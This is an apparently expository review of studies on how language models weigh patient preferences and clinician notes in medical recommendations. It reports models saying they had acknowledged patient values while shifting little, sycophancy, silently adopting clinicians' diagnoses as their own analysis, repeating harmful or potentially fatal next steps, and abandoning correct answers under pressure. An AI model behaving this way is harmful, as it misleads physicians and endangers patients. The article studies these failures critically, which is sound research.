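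In the first arrangement, the programmers fix one probability threshold for everybody, say 80%. The program recommends follow-up for any patient above it, and the doctor sees neither the probability nor the threshold. In the second, the program sets a personal threshold from the patient's answers to questions about her attitude to risk. One sample question is whether she would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. In the third, the program also reports the probability to the doctor, who decides on follow-up based on what the patient wants.

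Creel and her co-authors object to the first arrangement, a fixed threshold, because it ignores the patient's values. Patients differ in how they weigh a needless procedure against a missed cancer, so no single threshold suits them all. It also hides how close the decision was. For example, if the cutoff is 80%, patients with estimated probabilities of 79% and 2% get the same message.

Under the threshold formula, a threshold of 80% is correct only if *H* / (*H* + *B*) = 0.8, which makes *H* four times as large as *B*. Programmers who set that threshold would be assuming that an unnecessary investigation is four times as bad as catching a cancer is good. The 80% is only the article's illustration, but hardly any patient would agree with the judgement behind it, and a doctor who saw only "no follow-up needed" couldn't detect it. The article also suggests a threshold of 90% or more for a patient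 who is averse to treatment, which implies that *H* is at least nine times as large as *B*. Even a personal threshold can therefore misrepresent the patient's values if someone picks the number without working out what it implies.

The second arrangement uses the patient's values but leaves out the doctor's judgement. Stanford HAI reports that patient groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected both arrangements that excluded the doctor and preferred versions of the third, which Creel and her co-authors recommend.

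The third arrangement has drawbacks. It takes time, and the doctor has to estimate in her head what the formula calculates exactly. Her own attitude to risk may replace the patient's without either of them noticing, which is a real possibility because the physicians in the ValuePrism study disagreed so much about the same dilemmas. Some patients have no settled view about false alarms and missed cancers, or have never heard that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them. Somebody still has to choose a default for these patients. The reported probability may also be less exact than it looks, especially if the program was trained on data from patients unlike this one.

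An automatic threshold avoids some of these problems because it applies a patient's answers the same way every time and records how they were used. The main objection is that no doctor is involved. Letting a doctor see the probability and overrule the recommendation would address this and keep most of the advantages. Even the third arrangement takes extra work with a language model. A scan reader calculates a probability anyway, but a physician has to ask a language model for one separately and can't assume it is well founded.

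### Putting a number on what a patient wants

Both arrangements that respect the patient's values depend on finding out what those values are. The standard gamble is one method, and Yu and colleagues describe two others. On a rating scale, the patient scores a state of health from worst to best possible, for example from 1 to 10. This is easy to understand but leaves out uncertainty, which is central to most medical decisions. In a time trade-off, she says how many years in good health she would value as much as a longer period in poorer health. If she values eight years in good health as much as ten years with severe breathlessness, that state has a utility of 0.8.

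Asking every patient these questions takes a long time, so researchers often survey a sample of the population and apply the average to everyone, which can mislead in an individual case. The two women with possible clots had ratios of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. Their average, 6 to 1, gives a threshold of 1/7, or about 0.14. At a probability of 0.15, both would get the drug, including the woman who should have waited.

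Individual answers are unstable too. Yu and colleagues warn that they depend on framing and context. A patient may accept an operation when told that nine in ten people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that one in ten die. The method of asking can also affect the result. In a standard gamble, someone who hates gambling with her life will refuse even a small risk of death to escape poor health, so the method assigns that health state a higher utility than she might give it on a rating scale. A time trade-off involves no gamble, but her answer depends on how much she cares about distant years.

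This instability matters when the decision is close. At a probability of 0.15, if rewording the question shifts a patient's ratio from 5:1 to 7:1, the plan changes from waiting to treatment. At 0.60, the same shift makes no difference. A rough idea of a patient's values is therefore enough in most cases, but the physician should ask again in different words when a small change in the answer would change the plan. Yu and colleagues also see a benefit in stating both probabilities and utilities explicitly, even when neither is certain.

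Patients rarely give ratios. They say they want to stay out of hospital, or that they would try anything. A physician who types such a statement into a model relies on the model to work out how the plan should change.

### Thirteen versions of two patients

Basu tested what models do with sentences like these, using two cases drawn from notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 that ended with a sentence from the patient. The 12 sentences expressed opposing preferences on six subjects: how much say the patient wanted, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional remedies. On risk, for example, the patient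 either wanted the safest option even if it offered less benefit, or accepted higher risks for a chance of a better result.

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered every version once, for 104 trials in total. In each trial, the model made a recommendation and rated it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu predicted in advance which way the rating should move for eight of the 12 sentences, but not for the other four, which were about the patient's say in the decision and the burden of treatment.

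| Model | Default rating | Average shift, in points | Shift as a share of the maximum | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

In every answer, every model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values, yet the average rating moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest possible shift on that scale is four points, so the ratings moved by 13% to 27% of the maximum, which matches the tables in Basu's paper. This is still a modest shift, but it is about four times the 3% to 7% that the paper's text mistakenly gives.

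Basu treats it as a form of misalignment when a model acknowledges a patient's wishes but barely acts on them, because the acknowledgement may reassure the physician. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment gives it limited support. The prompt told the models to integrate any stated preferences and then mark "true" or "false" for whether they had acknowledged those preferences, so perfect scores on that item show little more than that the models followed instructions. The experiment also did not establish how far the recommendations should have moved, and if a case was far from the threshold, the right shift may have been zero.

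How far a model's rating moved also depended heavily on its default, which the averages don't show. Claude's default was 2, so it could move down by only one point. By the paper's breakdown, its rating changed by an average of 1.5 points for the four sentences that called for more aggressive treatment and by only 0.25 for the four that called for less. GPT-5.2 started at 3.5 and showed the reverse pattern, with average changes of about 0.4 and 1.1 points respectively. Claude and Gemini both moved substantially, by two points, when the patient accepted more risk or wanted to live as long as possible. When either model failed to follow a prediction, its rating stayed the same rather than moving in the wrong direction.

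A large shift isn't always a good sign. When a patient asked to hear all the options so that she could decide for herself, DeepSeek-R1's rating changed by an average of 1.5 points. Her request was about who should decide and didn't indicate how much treatment she wanted. This change counts as sensitivity to her values in the average, but it looks more like the unrequested side effects researchers have found when they ask models to change one quality of a text.

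The experiment was a small pilot, as Basu acknowledges. It used two cases and one answer per version, and the models rated themselves on a scale that nobody had checked against clinicians' judgement. A model could have changed its plan considerably and kept the same rating, or changed its rating and kept much the same plan. The results are weaker evidence for ranking the four models than for concluding that models start from different defaults and respond unevenly.

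### Six attempted remedies

For the patient with chest discomfort, Basu then tried six additions to the prompt to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. The last column shows how many of the 13 ratings differed from the original run.

| Addition to the prompt | Average shift, in points | Moved as predicted | Ratings that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4 of 8 | |
| List the patient's values and explain their effect | 0.58 | 4 of 8 | 2 |
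| Score each treatment option on several criteria | 0.92 | 5 of 8 | 5 |
| Say what a patient with the opposite values would get | 0.92 | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Apply sample rules linking values to treatment | 0.92 | 4 of 8 | 5 |
| Send the answer to a second prompt for an ethics review | 0.67 | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Rate the model's own default leanings first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 | 5 |

The two most promising additions, scoring the options and rating the model's own leanings, each made one more of the eight sentences match the prediction. None of the differences was statistically significant.

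The ethics review could not have affected the model's recommendation, because the experiment recorded the reviewer's comments but never sent them back to the model. GPT-5.2 therefore received exactly the same prompt as in the original run, and two of its 13 ratings still changed with the randomness setting at zero, which gives an accidental measure of how much the ratings vary on their own. Two of the other additions changed no more than two ratings each. One case is too few to conclude that prompts can't help, but the most obvious remedy, asking the model to list the patient's values before it answers, showed no sign of helping.

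### Frightened patients

Real patients often express a preference as a fear. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, studied this in decisions about how to manage a brain aneurysm, where values matter a great deal. A brain aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in an artery. It may never burst, but a burst can kill, and the operations to prevent one carry their own dangers. Surgeons can close the aneurysm with a clip in open surgery, fill it with coils threaded through a blood vessel, or leave it alone and monitor it.

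The researchers used the records of 67 patients referred to an Australian hospital service in 2025. A specialist team had recommended observation for 49 of them and treatment for 18. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro four versions of each case, all with the same clinical facts. One version was a clinician's description, and another was a neutral account in the patient's own voice. Two more added a sentence to that account, expressing fear either of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered every version five times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

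Depending on the model and the change of wording, 78% to 97% of the definite recommendations were for the same course of action after the wording changed. The table totals the changes across the three models. It excludes cases where a model gave no definite recommendation, and its last two columns also include switches between clips and coils.

| Change in the prompt | From treatment to observation | From observation to treatment | New answer matched the team's | New answer did not match |
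|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's voice to neutral patient's voice | 13 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| Neutral patient to one afraid of treatment | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Neutral patient to one afraid of no treatment | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The change of voice altered 38 recommendations, more than the two fears combined, although the neutral account contained no preference. In 16 of those 38, a model replaced clips with coils, and none switched from coils to clips. The better operation for an aneurysm shouldn't depend on who is describing it, though there may be good reasons to word advice differently for a patient than for a colleague. This is the opposite of what the threshold rule requires, because the plan changed while the facts and values stayed the same.

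The fears had little consistent effect on the choice between treatment and observation. When patients feared treatment, the models switched to observation in five cases and to treatment in seven. Narayan and colleagues interpret the changes as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. These counts don't fit that explanation well, because a sycophantic model should have recommended treatment less often to people who feared it. The fears did change other parts of the output. ChatGPT recommended coils to 28 patients who were afraid of going untreated, compared with 21 in the neutral version. When patients feared treatment, Claude gave no definite recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases, including ten where it had recommended treatment in the neutral version.

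The researchers regard Claude's reluctance as a failure to guide patients when they most need it. But a patient who fears the operation may believe it is more dangerous than it is, in which case she needs accurate figures. Or she may know the figures and still dread having her skull opened, in which case *H* is larger for her and the threshold should rise. Finding out which is true before making a recommendation would be good practice. Counting uncommitted answers doesn't show whether Claude was trying to find out or avoiding the question.

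A similar doubt applies to the comparison with the specialist team. The two fears together led to 18 new answers that differed from the team's decision and 10 that matched it, and Narayan and colleagues count those 18 as harmful. But the team made its decisions about the real patients, before the researchers added the fears. It might have decided differently for a patient with a deep and informed fear of surgery.

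The study also doesn't include cases in which a physician reports the patient's fear in her own words, as physicians usually do when they consult a model. The models always gave a definite answer in the 67 cases written in a clinician's voice, so she would probably get firmer answers than her patients do. It is unknown whether those answers would take the patient's fear into account.

### Telling a model which value to put first

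A more direct approach is to instruct the model to favour a particular value. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tried this with 62 scenarios about medical triage, the sorting of patients by priority. They picked six traits that vary among people who make triage decisions, such as risk aversion, fairness, and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. Each scenario offered one choice that someone high in a trait would make and one that someone low in it would make. A prompt defined the trait and told the model whether to act as someone high or low in it.

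The prompt raised the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 13B matched the requested choice from about half to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones. The researchers raised these rates to 83% and 86% with a form of weighted voting. They sampled five answers under a prompt for the requested end of the trait and five under a prompt for the opposite end, then counted the second set as votes against. The method failed on Falcon 7B, one of the smaller models, which stayed near 50%.

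Weighted voting removes a model's default leaning, but it can overcorrect. Suppose a model picks option A three times and option B twice when told to be risk-averse, and picks A all five times when told to be risk-seeking. Subtracting the risk-seeking votes from the risk-averse votes gives A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2. The method returns B, although the model picked A more often when told to be risk-averse. This happens because the method selects the option that best distinguishes a risk-averse decision-maker from a risk-seeking one, which may not be the option a risk-averse person would choose.

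The scenarios were also easier than a consultation, where a patient may have several competing wishes. They were designed to make the link between each choice and its trait obvious to a human reader, and they usually tested one trait at a time. A high score shows that a model can recognise which option fits a description.

A clinical model should not follow every value, either. *ALIGN* (2025), which demonstrates software for this kind of steering, includes a case with an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop the theft. The thief's injuries are worse, and the unsteered model treats him first. When set to high moral desert, the model treats the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". The steering worked as intended, but the result conflicts with the ordinary medical rule that the more urgent injury comes first. Patients' values should count heavily in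 decisions about their own bodies, but much less in decisions about who else gets treated.

Models can apply the same acceptable value differently. When Kohane asked three models to name the principles behind their triage choices, all of them cited favouring the worst-off. One pair of patients consisted of a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o and Claude prioritised the younger patient because the cancer was more threatening, while Gemini prioritised the older patient and gave that patient's age as the reason. A physician who told all three models to favour the worst-off could therefore get opposite recommendations that all follow the instruction.

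Kohane also told the models to prioritize the patient who would gain more quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's health. GPT-4o became perfectly consistent from one run to the next, but its agreement with his own choices fell from 0.17 to 0.09. This change received the highest score in the experiment on his index of how well a model adapts, which rewards consistency as much as agreement. These results don't show whether GPT-4o followed the instruction. It could have answered consistently without following it, and low agreement with Kohane doesn't show that it failed to, because he hadn't made his choices by counting life years.

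Newer models respond very strongly to explicit instructions, at least outside medicine. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with instructions to favour one value at a time. The chosen value rose to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, including values the models initially disfavoured, such as power and hedonism. For clinical use, however, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* describes steering a model to a different value profile as an open question and cites earlier evidence that models are hard to move from their defaults.

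Models can also weigh values differently when nobody mentions values. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested models on ethical dilemmas about patients with rare diseases and varied who was making the decision. The models chose options that favoured autonomy and beneficence more often when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since committees often have to divide resources among many patients. But a physician who mentions in passing that a case is going to committee could get a recommendation that gives her patient's wishes less weight.

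Strong obedience to an instruction to put a value first is compatible with Basu's modest shifts, because most patients don't mean that a value should always come first. The woman who fears a clot wants that fear to count heavily. If a model put avoiding a missed clot first in every case, *B* would in effect become infinitely larger than *H* and the threshold would fall to zero, so anyone with the slightest chance of a clot would get a blood thinner. That would be over-steering, even though the value is the patient's own. She needs a model that gives her preference the right weight, and a test of this would have to measure how much weight the model gives it.

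Researchers could use the threshold formula to test whether a model weighs a patient's preferences correctly. They could describe patients with ratios of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, vary the findings so that the chance of a clot runs from 5% to 40%, and record the probability at which the model switches from recommending waiting to recommending treatment. A model that weighed the preferences correctly would switch near 10% for the first patient and near 25% for the second. Researchers would also need to ask the model for its probability estimate each time, which none of these experiments did, to check that it gave the same estimate for two patients with the same findings.

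## What happens to the model's analysis when the physician states a diagnosis first?

Physicians usually have an opinion about a case before they consult a model. They may paste in their whole assessment, including possible diagnoses and the tests they plan to order. The model should still analyze the patient's findings independently.

Researchers from Stanford and Microsoft tested whether models do this, using difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Records series. Each case presents a real patient's history, examination and test results, then explains how expert clinicians worked out the diagnosis. The researchers cut each case off where the experts' reasoning began. They started with 78 cases published between January 2024 and January 2026 and kept 61, dropping the other 17 mostly because the opening presentation didn't contain enough information to reach the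 diagnosis.

Each model analysed every case under three conditions. In the first, it worked from the case description alone. In the second, it also received expert context, meaning the diagnoses the journal's clinicians had considered and the tests that led them to the answer. The correct diagnosis was always on that list. In the third, it received misleading context. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the experts' list and replaced the tests with poor next steps that an inexperienced physician might suggest.

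One patient was a young adult with severe anaemia and exhaustion caused by pernicious anaemia, in which the body fails to absorb vitamin B12. The expert note listed this disease alongside viral infections, blood cancers and several other possibilities, and suggested measuring vitamin B12. The misleading note left out pernicious anaemia but kept the other possibilities. Its suggested next steps were high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

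The researchers tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. They ran several with different amounts of reasoning before the answer, for 21 configurations in all. Because a model's answers vary, each configuration analysed each case 20 times per condition, for a total of 1,220 runs per condition.

The instructions required the model to carry out its own analysis before considering the clinician's input, without mimicking the clinician, and then to write a second, combined list that labeled each item with its source. But this only controls the order in which the model writes. A human colleague could draw up a list before opening the referral letter, whereas the model already has the clinician's note in its context when it predicts the first word of its own analysis.

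### Measuring content steering

A model and a clinician who read the same case will name some of the same diagnoses anyway, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. The researchers therefore counted how many of the clinician's items appeared in the model's answer with and without the note, and took the difference:

content steering = overlap after exposure − overlap alone

For the 67-year-old woman with breathlessness and chest pain, the model alone lists a blood clot, pneumonia and a strained muscle. Her physician's note lists pneumonia, a cracked rib and pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lungs), so the two lists share one diagnosis. After reading the note, the model lists pneumonia, pleurisy, a blood clot and a cracked rib. The overlap is now three, so the steering is 3 − 1 = 2. This measure doesn't reflect the clot's fall from first place to third, so the researchers also recorded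 where the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list.

Another model, GPT-5.1, did the counting. It accepted synonyms and useful broader categories, such as "vasculitis" for a particular kind of vasculitis. A clinician checked samples of its judgments and found few errors.

The models agreed with the clinicians much more when given expert context. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinicians rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Matching three next steps is harder because the expert notes contained only about 3.5 per case.

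The two figures cover different parts of the model's response. For diagnoses, the researchers looked only at the list the model presented as its own. For next steps, they searched the whole response, including the combined plan, where the model was supposed to credit the clinician. Some of the rise in shared next steps may therefore be open agreement with the clinician's plan.

### Correct diagnoses gained and lost

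All 21 configurations listed the correct diagnosis more often when given expert context, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading context lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them. For seven of the 21 configurations, the table gives the share of runs in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list.

| Configuration | Alone | With expert context | With misleading context |
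|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |

These models lost an average of 5.4 points, but few lost close to that amount. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning lost none. Two of the older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, account for about two-fifths of the total loss. The other 19 configurations lost an average of about 3.5 points.

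The notes also affected which diagnosis was listed first, which matters because a physician in a hurry may read little beyond the first entry. Expert context made all 21 configurations more likely to list the correct diagnosis first, and misleading context made 13 of them significantly less likely to do so.

### How much of the gain is copying?

The expert note contained the answer, so a model could have improved by copying the list without thinking about the patient. The configurations in the table scored between 45% and 83% on their own, and between 87% and 97% with the expert note. These results suggest a good deal of copying, because reading a short list wouldn't make Llama 3.3 nearly as good at diagnosis as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

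Copying can't easily explain why the models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. The note offered several plausible diagnoses without saying which was right, so a model still had to choose between them. The models probably did some reasoning to make that choice, but the clinician had supplied the hardest part, because recognising the right answer on a list is easier than thinking of it unaided. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the models' contribution from the clinician's. Adding an equally plausible wrong diagnosis to the expert list would help separate them, because a model that was only copying would adopt it as readily as the right one.

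A model can accept good suggestions without being as easily misled as GPT-4o. The expert note eliminated about 80% of the misses that GPT-4o and GPT-5 with high reasoning each made alone, but GPT-5 lost less than two points with the misleading note. Gemini 3 Pro was even harder to mislead, but the expert note eliminated only about 44% of its misses.

### Misleading by omission

The misleading note omitted the correct diagnosis but contained no argument for a wrong one, so the 5.4-point loss is weak evidence of how a model responds to a physician who is confidently wrong. In a separate experiment where clinicians argued for a wrong diagnosis, some models abandoned a correct answer almost every time.

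It isn't clear why a model should leave out a disease because the clinician's note does. One possible reason is that the instructions asked for three to seven diagnoses, so a model that adopted five of the clinician's had room for at most two of its own. The model may also have treated the omission of a disease such as pernicious anaemia as evidence that a competent physician had examined the patient and ruled it out. That would justify moving the disease down the list, but hardly removing it when the blood results still point to it. The poor next steps could also have contributed, since a plan to give steroids suggests a disease that steroids treat. The researchers changed the diagnoses and the next steps together, so we can't tell from their results which did more harm.

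The test was easier than clinical practice in one respect, because the models always received the full case description, including every finding that contradicted the note. A physician who suspects pneumonia may enter the cough but forget the swollen calf, and the model would then be less likely to correct her.

Some of the published cases could have been in the models' training data, which may also have protected the models from the misleading note. For 17 configurations, the researchers could compare cases published before and after the training data ended, and they report no consistent difference in how often the models found the diagnosis. But their detailed figures show that the misleading note lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the earlier cases and 5.6 points on the later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, held steady on the earlier cases but fell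 from 66.0% to 58.5% on the later ones.

This is only suggestive, because the later cases may have been easier to get wrong and several configurations of the same model aren't independent evidence. But a physician's next patient won't be in any model's training data, so the results on later cases are probably the better guide to practice.

### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading notes contained 259 poor next steps, between three and six per case. A medical student drafted them and an experienced clinician reviewed them. A clinician with at least five years' experience read each full case and used a World Health Organization scale to rate the harm from every step as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. A rating of death meant that the step would probably kill the patient or hasten death in the short term.

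A second clinician independently rated 114 of the steps and chose the same label for 78.1% of them (kappa 0.716). Kappa rose to between 0.81 and 0.88 when near misses were penalised less, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring labels. Where the two clinicians differed, the researchers kept the more severe label, which may slightly inflate the worst categories. They then removed 13 harmless steps, leaving 246.

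The next table averages the results over all 21 configurations. The numbers of steps are worked out from the published percentages.

| Potential harm | Steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models repeated the most dangerous steps least often, which is somewhat reassuring. The 32.1% is easy to misread because it counts a step that appeared once in 20 runs the same as one that appeared ten times, while a physician normally asks only once. Together, the two columns imply that if a physician proposed a potentially fatal step, the model would repeat it in between 4% and 19% of consultations, on average. Some of these repetitions would have happened anyway, because a model may suggest antibiotics or a CT scan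 even when the physician hasn't proposed them.

The models also differed greatly in how often they repeated harmful steps. GPT-4o repeated eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps in more than half its runs, and Llama 3.3 repeated nine. GPT-5 without reasoning repeated 11 at least once, but no more than two of them in more than half its runs. A physician using GPT-5 would therefore be less likely to see the same dangerous suggestion every time, though she could still see one in any single use. The Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, repeated the fewest harmful steps overall.

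Gemini also left out much of the good advice. Its configurations included between 51% and 55% of the experts' helpful next steps in most of their runs, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o. A physician who proposed the right test would often have found it missing from Gemini's plan.

On average across the 21 configurations, models included 73.1% of the helpful steps in most runs and only about 17% of the harmful ones. So they didn't blindly copy the clinician's advice, but the gap overstates how selective they were, because they would have included many of the helpful steps without it.

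### Notes from real clinicians

A medical student and a clinician constructed the notes in the main experiment, so the researchers repeated it with notes written by practising clinicians. These notes came from an earlier study in which 28 clinicians worked through some or all of six cases based on real patients, producing 92 assessments. The cases had never been published, so they were unlikely to be in any training data. The researchers gave the assessments to GPT-4o unedited.

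In 25 of the 92, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and left out the steps needed to find it. These served as the misleading notes. In three of the six cases, they had no effect, and GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis every time. In a fourth case, the share of runs listing the correct diagnosis fell from 100% to 77.5%. In a fifth, it fell from 90.0% (162 of 180 runs) to 2.2% (four runs). No clinician had written a misleading note for the sixth case.

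Nine of the 14 clinicians who worked on the case with the collapse had written a misleading note. GPT-4o could have corrected nearly all of them if it had answered before reading their notes, but after reading the notes it corrected almost none. The danger also exists in cases that clinicians find easier, and some hard cases don't have it. On another case, eight of 12 clinicians wrote misleading notes, but GPT-4o still found the diagnosis in every run.

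These notes were a harsher test than the constructed ones in one way, because they still contained the clinicians' own wrong ideas. The evidence is also narrower, because almost all of the damage came from one case and GPT-4o was the most easily misled model in the main experiment. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it already solved these cases almost perfectly on its own, so a stronger model had little room to do better.

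### Why silent copying is harder to notice

Content steering resembles sycophancy, but the two are easy to tell apart in a conversation. A sycophantic response tells the physician that she is right, and she can discount this because she knows what she told the model. With content steering, her diagnoses reappear in a list presented as the model's own analysis, with no comment on her opinion, so she may take them for independent confirmation. Content steering can also be useful, since it includes cases where the model adopts a good idea it had overlooked.

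An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the physician treating the breathless woman estimates a 40% chance of pneumonia. Working alone, the model ranks pneumonia first for 80% of similar patients who have it and for 20% of those who don't. If it ranks pneumonia first for this woman, the odds of pneumonia become 40 × 80 to 60 × 20, so the physician's estimate should rise to 73%.

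Now suppose the model has read her suspicion, and this makes it put pneumonia first for 95% of the patients who have it and 85% of those who don't. The odds become 40 × 95 to 60 × 85, a chance of 43%. The model's agreement now barely raises the chance from 40%, yet the list on her screen could be the same in both situations. She could tell which one she was in by running the case again without her note, as the researchers did, but few physicians would have the time.

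An omission is even harder to spot than a bad idea the model has copied, because the physician can at least see the copied idea on the list and question it. If her note causes the model to leave a blood clot off the list, nothing on the screen shows that the model would otherwise have included it. She is also the person least likely to notice that it's missing, since she hadn't thought of it herself.

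### Newer models

The researchers ran these tests in December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models tested here, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the newer ones. Studies of related problems give some idea of how the newer models might behave.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to open pressure from patients. A simulated patient described their symptoms, received a diagnosis and then insisted on a different, wrong one for three turns without adding any findings. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. The rate was lower for two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%). Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a made-up disease.

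This is progress on sycophancy, but counting how often a model agrees with the patient can miss many of the changes in its diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to something other than what the patient had proposed. The study also doesn't show how these models respond to physicians, whose opinions may carry more weight with a model than a patient's.

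Recent models still often abandon correct answers when given a false medical claim. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice medical questions and added one false statement supporting a wrong answer, sometimes presented as a guideline or a hospital document. Across 11 model configurations, models abandoned an average of 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning abandoned 36.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning, which scored best on the original questions, abandoned 65.0%.

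Some of those changes may have been reasonable. A model that reads about a new guideline threshold cannot check it from the question alone, and clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer still held in only 84.3% of them. Misleading claims also led models to abandon far fewer of their correct answers (18.7%) when each answer option came with a supporting statement, including a true one for the correct option.

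The result for Gemini is still striking, because its predecessor had resisted misleading notes better than almost any other model. The difference could come from the new version or from the test. Zhou and colleagues gave the models a false statement, while the misleading notes in the earlier experiment mostly left something out. A hospital that chose a model because it coped well with incomplete notes would still need to test it on notes that contain a mistake.

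## When physician and model disagree, how readily should the model give way?

A physician's note can influence a model before it answers, but a disagreement starts after the model has named a diagnosis and the physician replies that she thinks it is something else. The model may drop a correct diagnosis if it changes its answer, but if it doesn't, it may be ignoring the only one of the two who has examined the patient.

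### When an opinion is evidence

A physician's bare opinion may reflect a finding she didn't type in, such as crackling in the breathless woman's lung. How much it should change the model's estimate depends on how well such opinions distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. Suppose the model puts the woman's chance of pneumonia at 20% from the typed findings alone, and her physician replies that she thinks it is pneumonia. Suppose physicians who have examined patients with these typed findings give that opinion for 60% of those who have pneumonia and 15% of those who don't. The odds of pneumonia become 20 × 60 to 80 × 15, which is even, so the model's estimate should rise to 50%.

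The physician's opinion should change the model's estimate much less if she has only read the same notes as the model, because it then mostly repeats evidence the model has already used. If she says "pneumonia" for 30% of the patients who have it and 25% of those who don't, for example, the estimate should rise only to 23%.

The model can't tell these situations apart unless the physician types in what she noticed, which it could ask her to do. But some clinical impressions are hard to put into words, such as the sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest. A model that ignored every opinion given without a stated finding would lose that information.

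A physician's insistence on a diagnosis is weaker evidence than her opinion itself. If she says "pneumonia" three times, the estimate should stay close to 50%, because repetition mainly shows how sure she is. She may also have rechecked the chart after the model objected, which would add some evidence.

The model should keep reporting its own estimate even when the physician's opinion is well founded. If it raises its estimate from 20% to 50% because of her opinion, and she takes the new figure as independent confirmation, she counts her own impression twice. She would learn more if the model reported that the findings she typed support 20% and that her examination may justify a higher figure.

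In nearly all the experiments, the physician had no observation that the model lacked, so the researchers could count every move toward a wrong opinion as a failure. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, state this standard explicitly: without new evidence, a model should keep a correct answer. That is fair for an exam question, which contains everything needed to answer it, but a model advising on a real patient may not have all the findings. The experiments show how far models move for an opinion that adds no evidence, but not whether they would move by the right amount for a physician who had heard the crackling.

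### Arguing for the right diagnosis and for a wrong one

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed their experiment on clinicians' notes with one on arguments, using the same journal cases and models. They continued the conversations in which the model had read the expert note and listed the correct diagnosis, and asked it to choose the single most likely diagnosis. The models chose correctly in 38.1% (Llama 3.3) to 68.0% (Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning) of runs.

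In the next message, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a wrong one if it had been right. The model then had to review the argument and give a final diagnosis, either keeping its first choice or changing it.

In one such message, the clinician argued that the patient with pernicious anaemia instead had cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies destroy red blood cells. The clinician gave five reasons, including an antibody test result, a very high level of an enzyme that damaged cells release, and an enlarged spleen. The wording was forceful, with the antibody result described as "diagnostic". But all five reasons came from the case description, so the clinician offered a new interpretation without any new facts.

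Corrigibility is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected when given the argument for the right diagnosis. Resilience is the share of right answers that it kept when given the argument for a plausible wrong one. The last column of the table is the rate at which the model gave way to a clinician who was right, minus the rate at which it gave way to one who was wrong.

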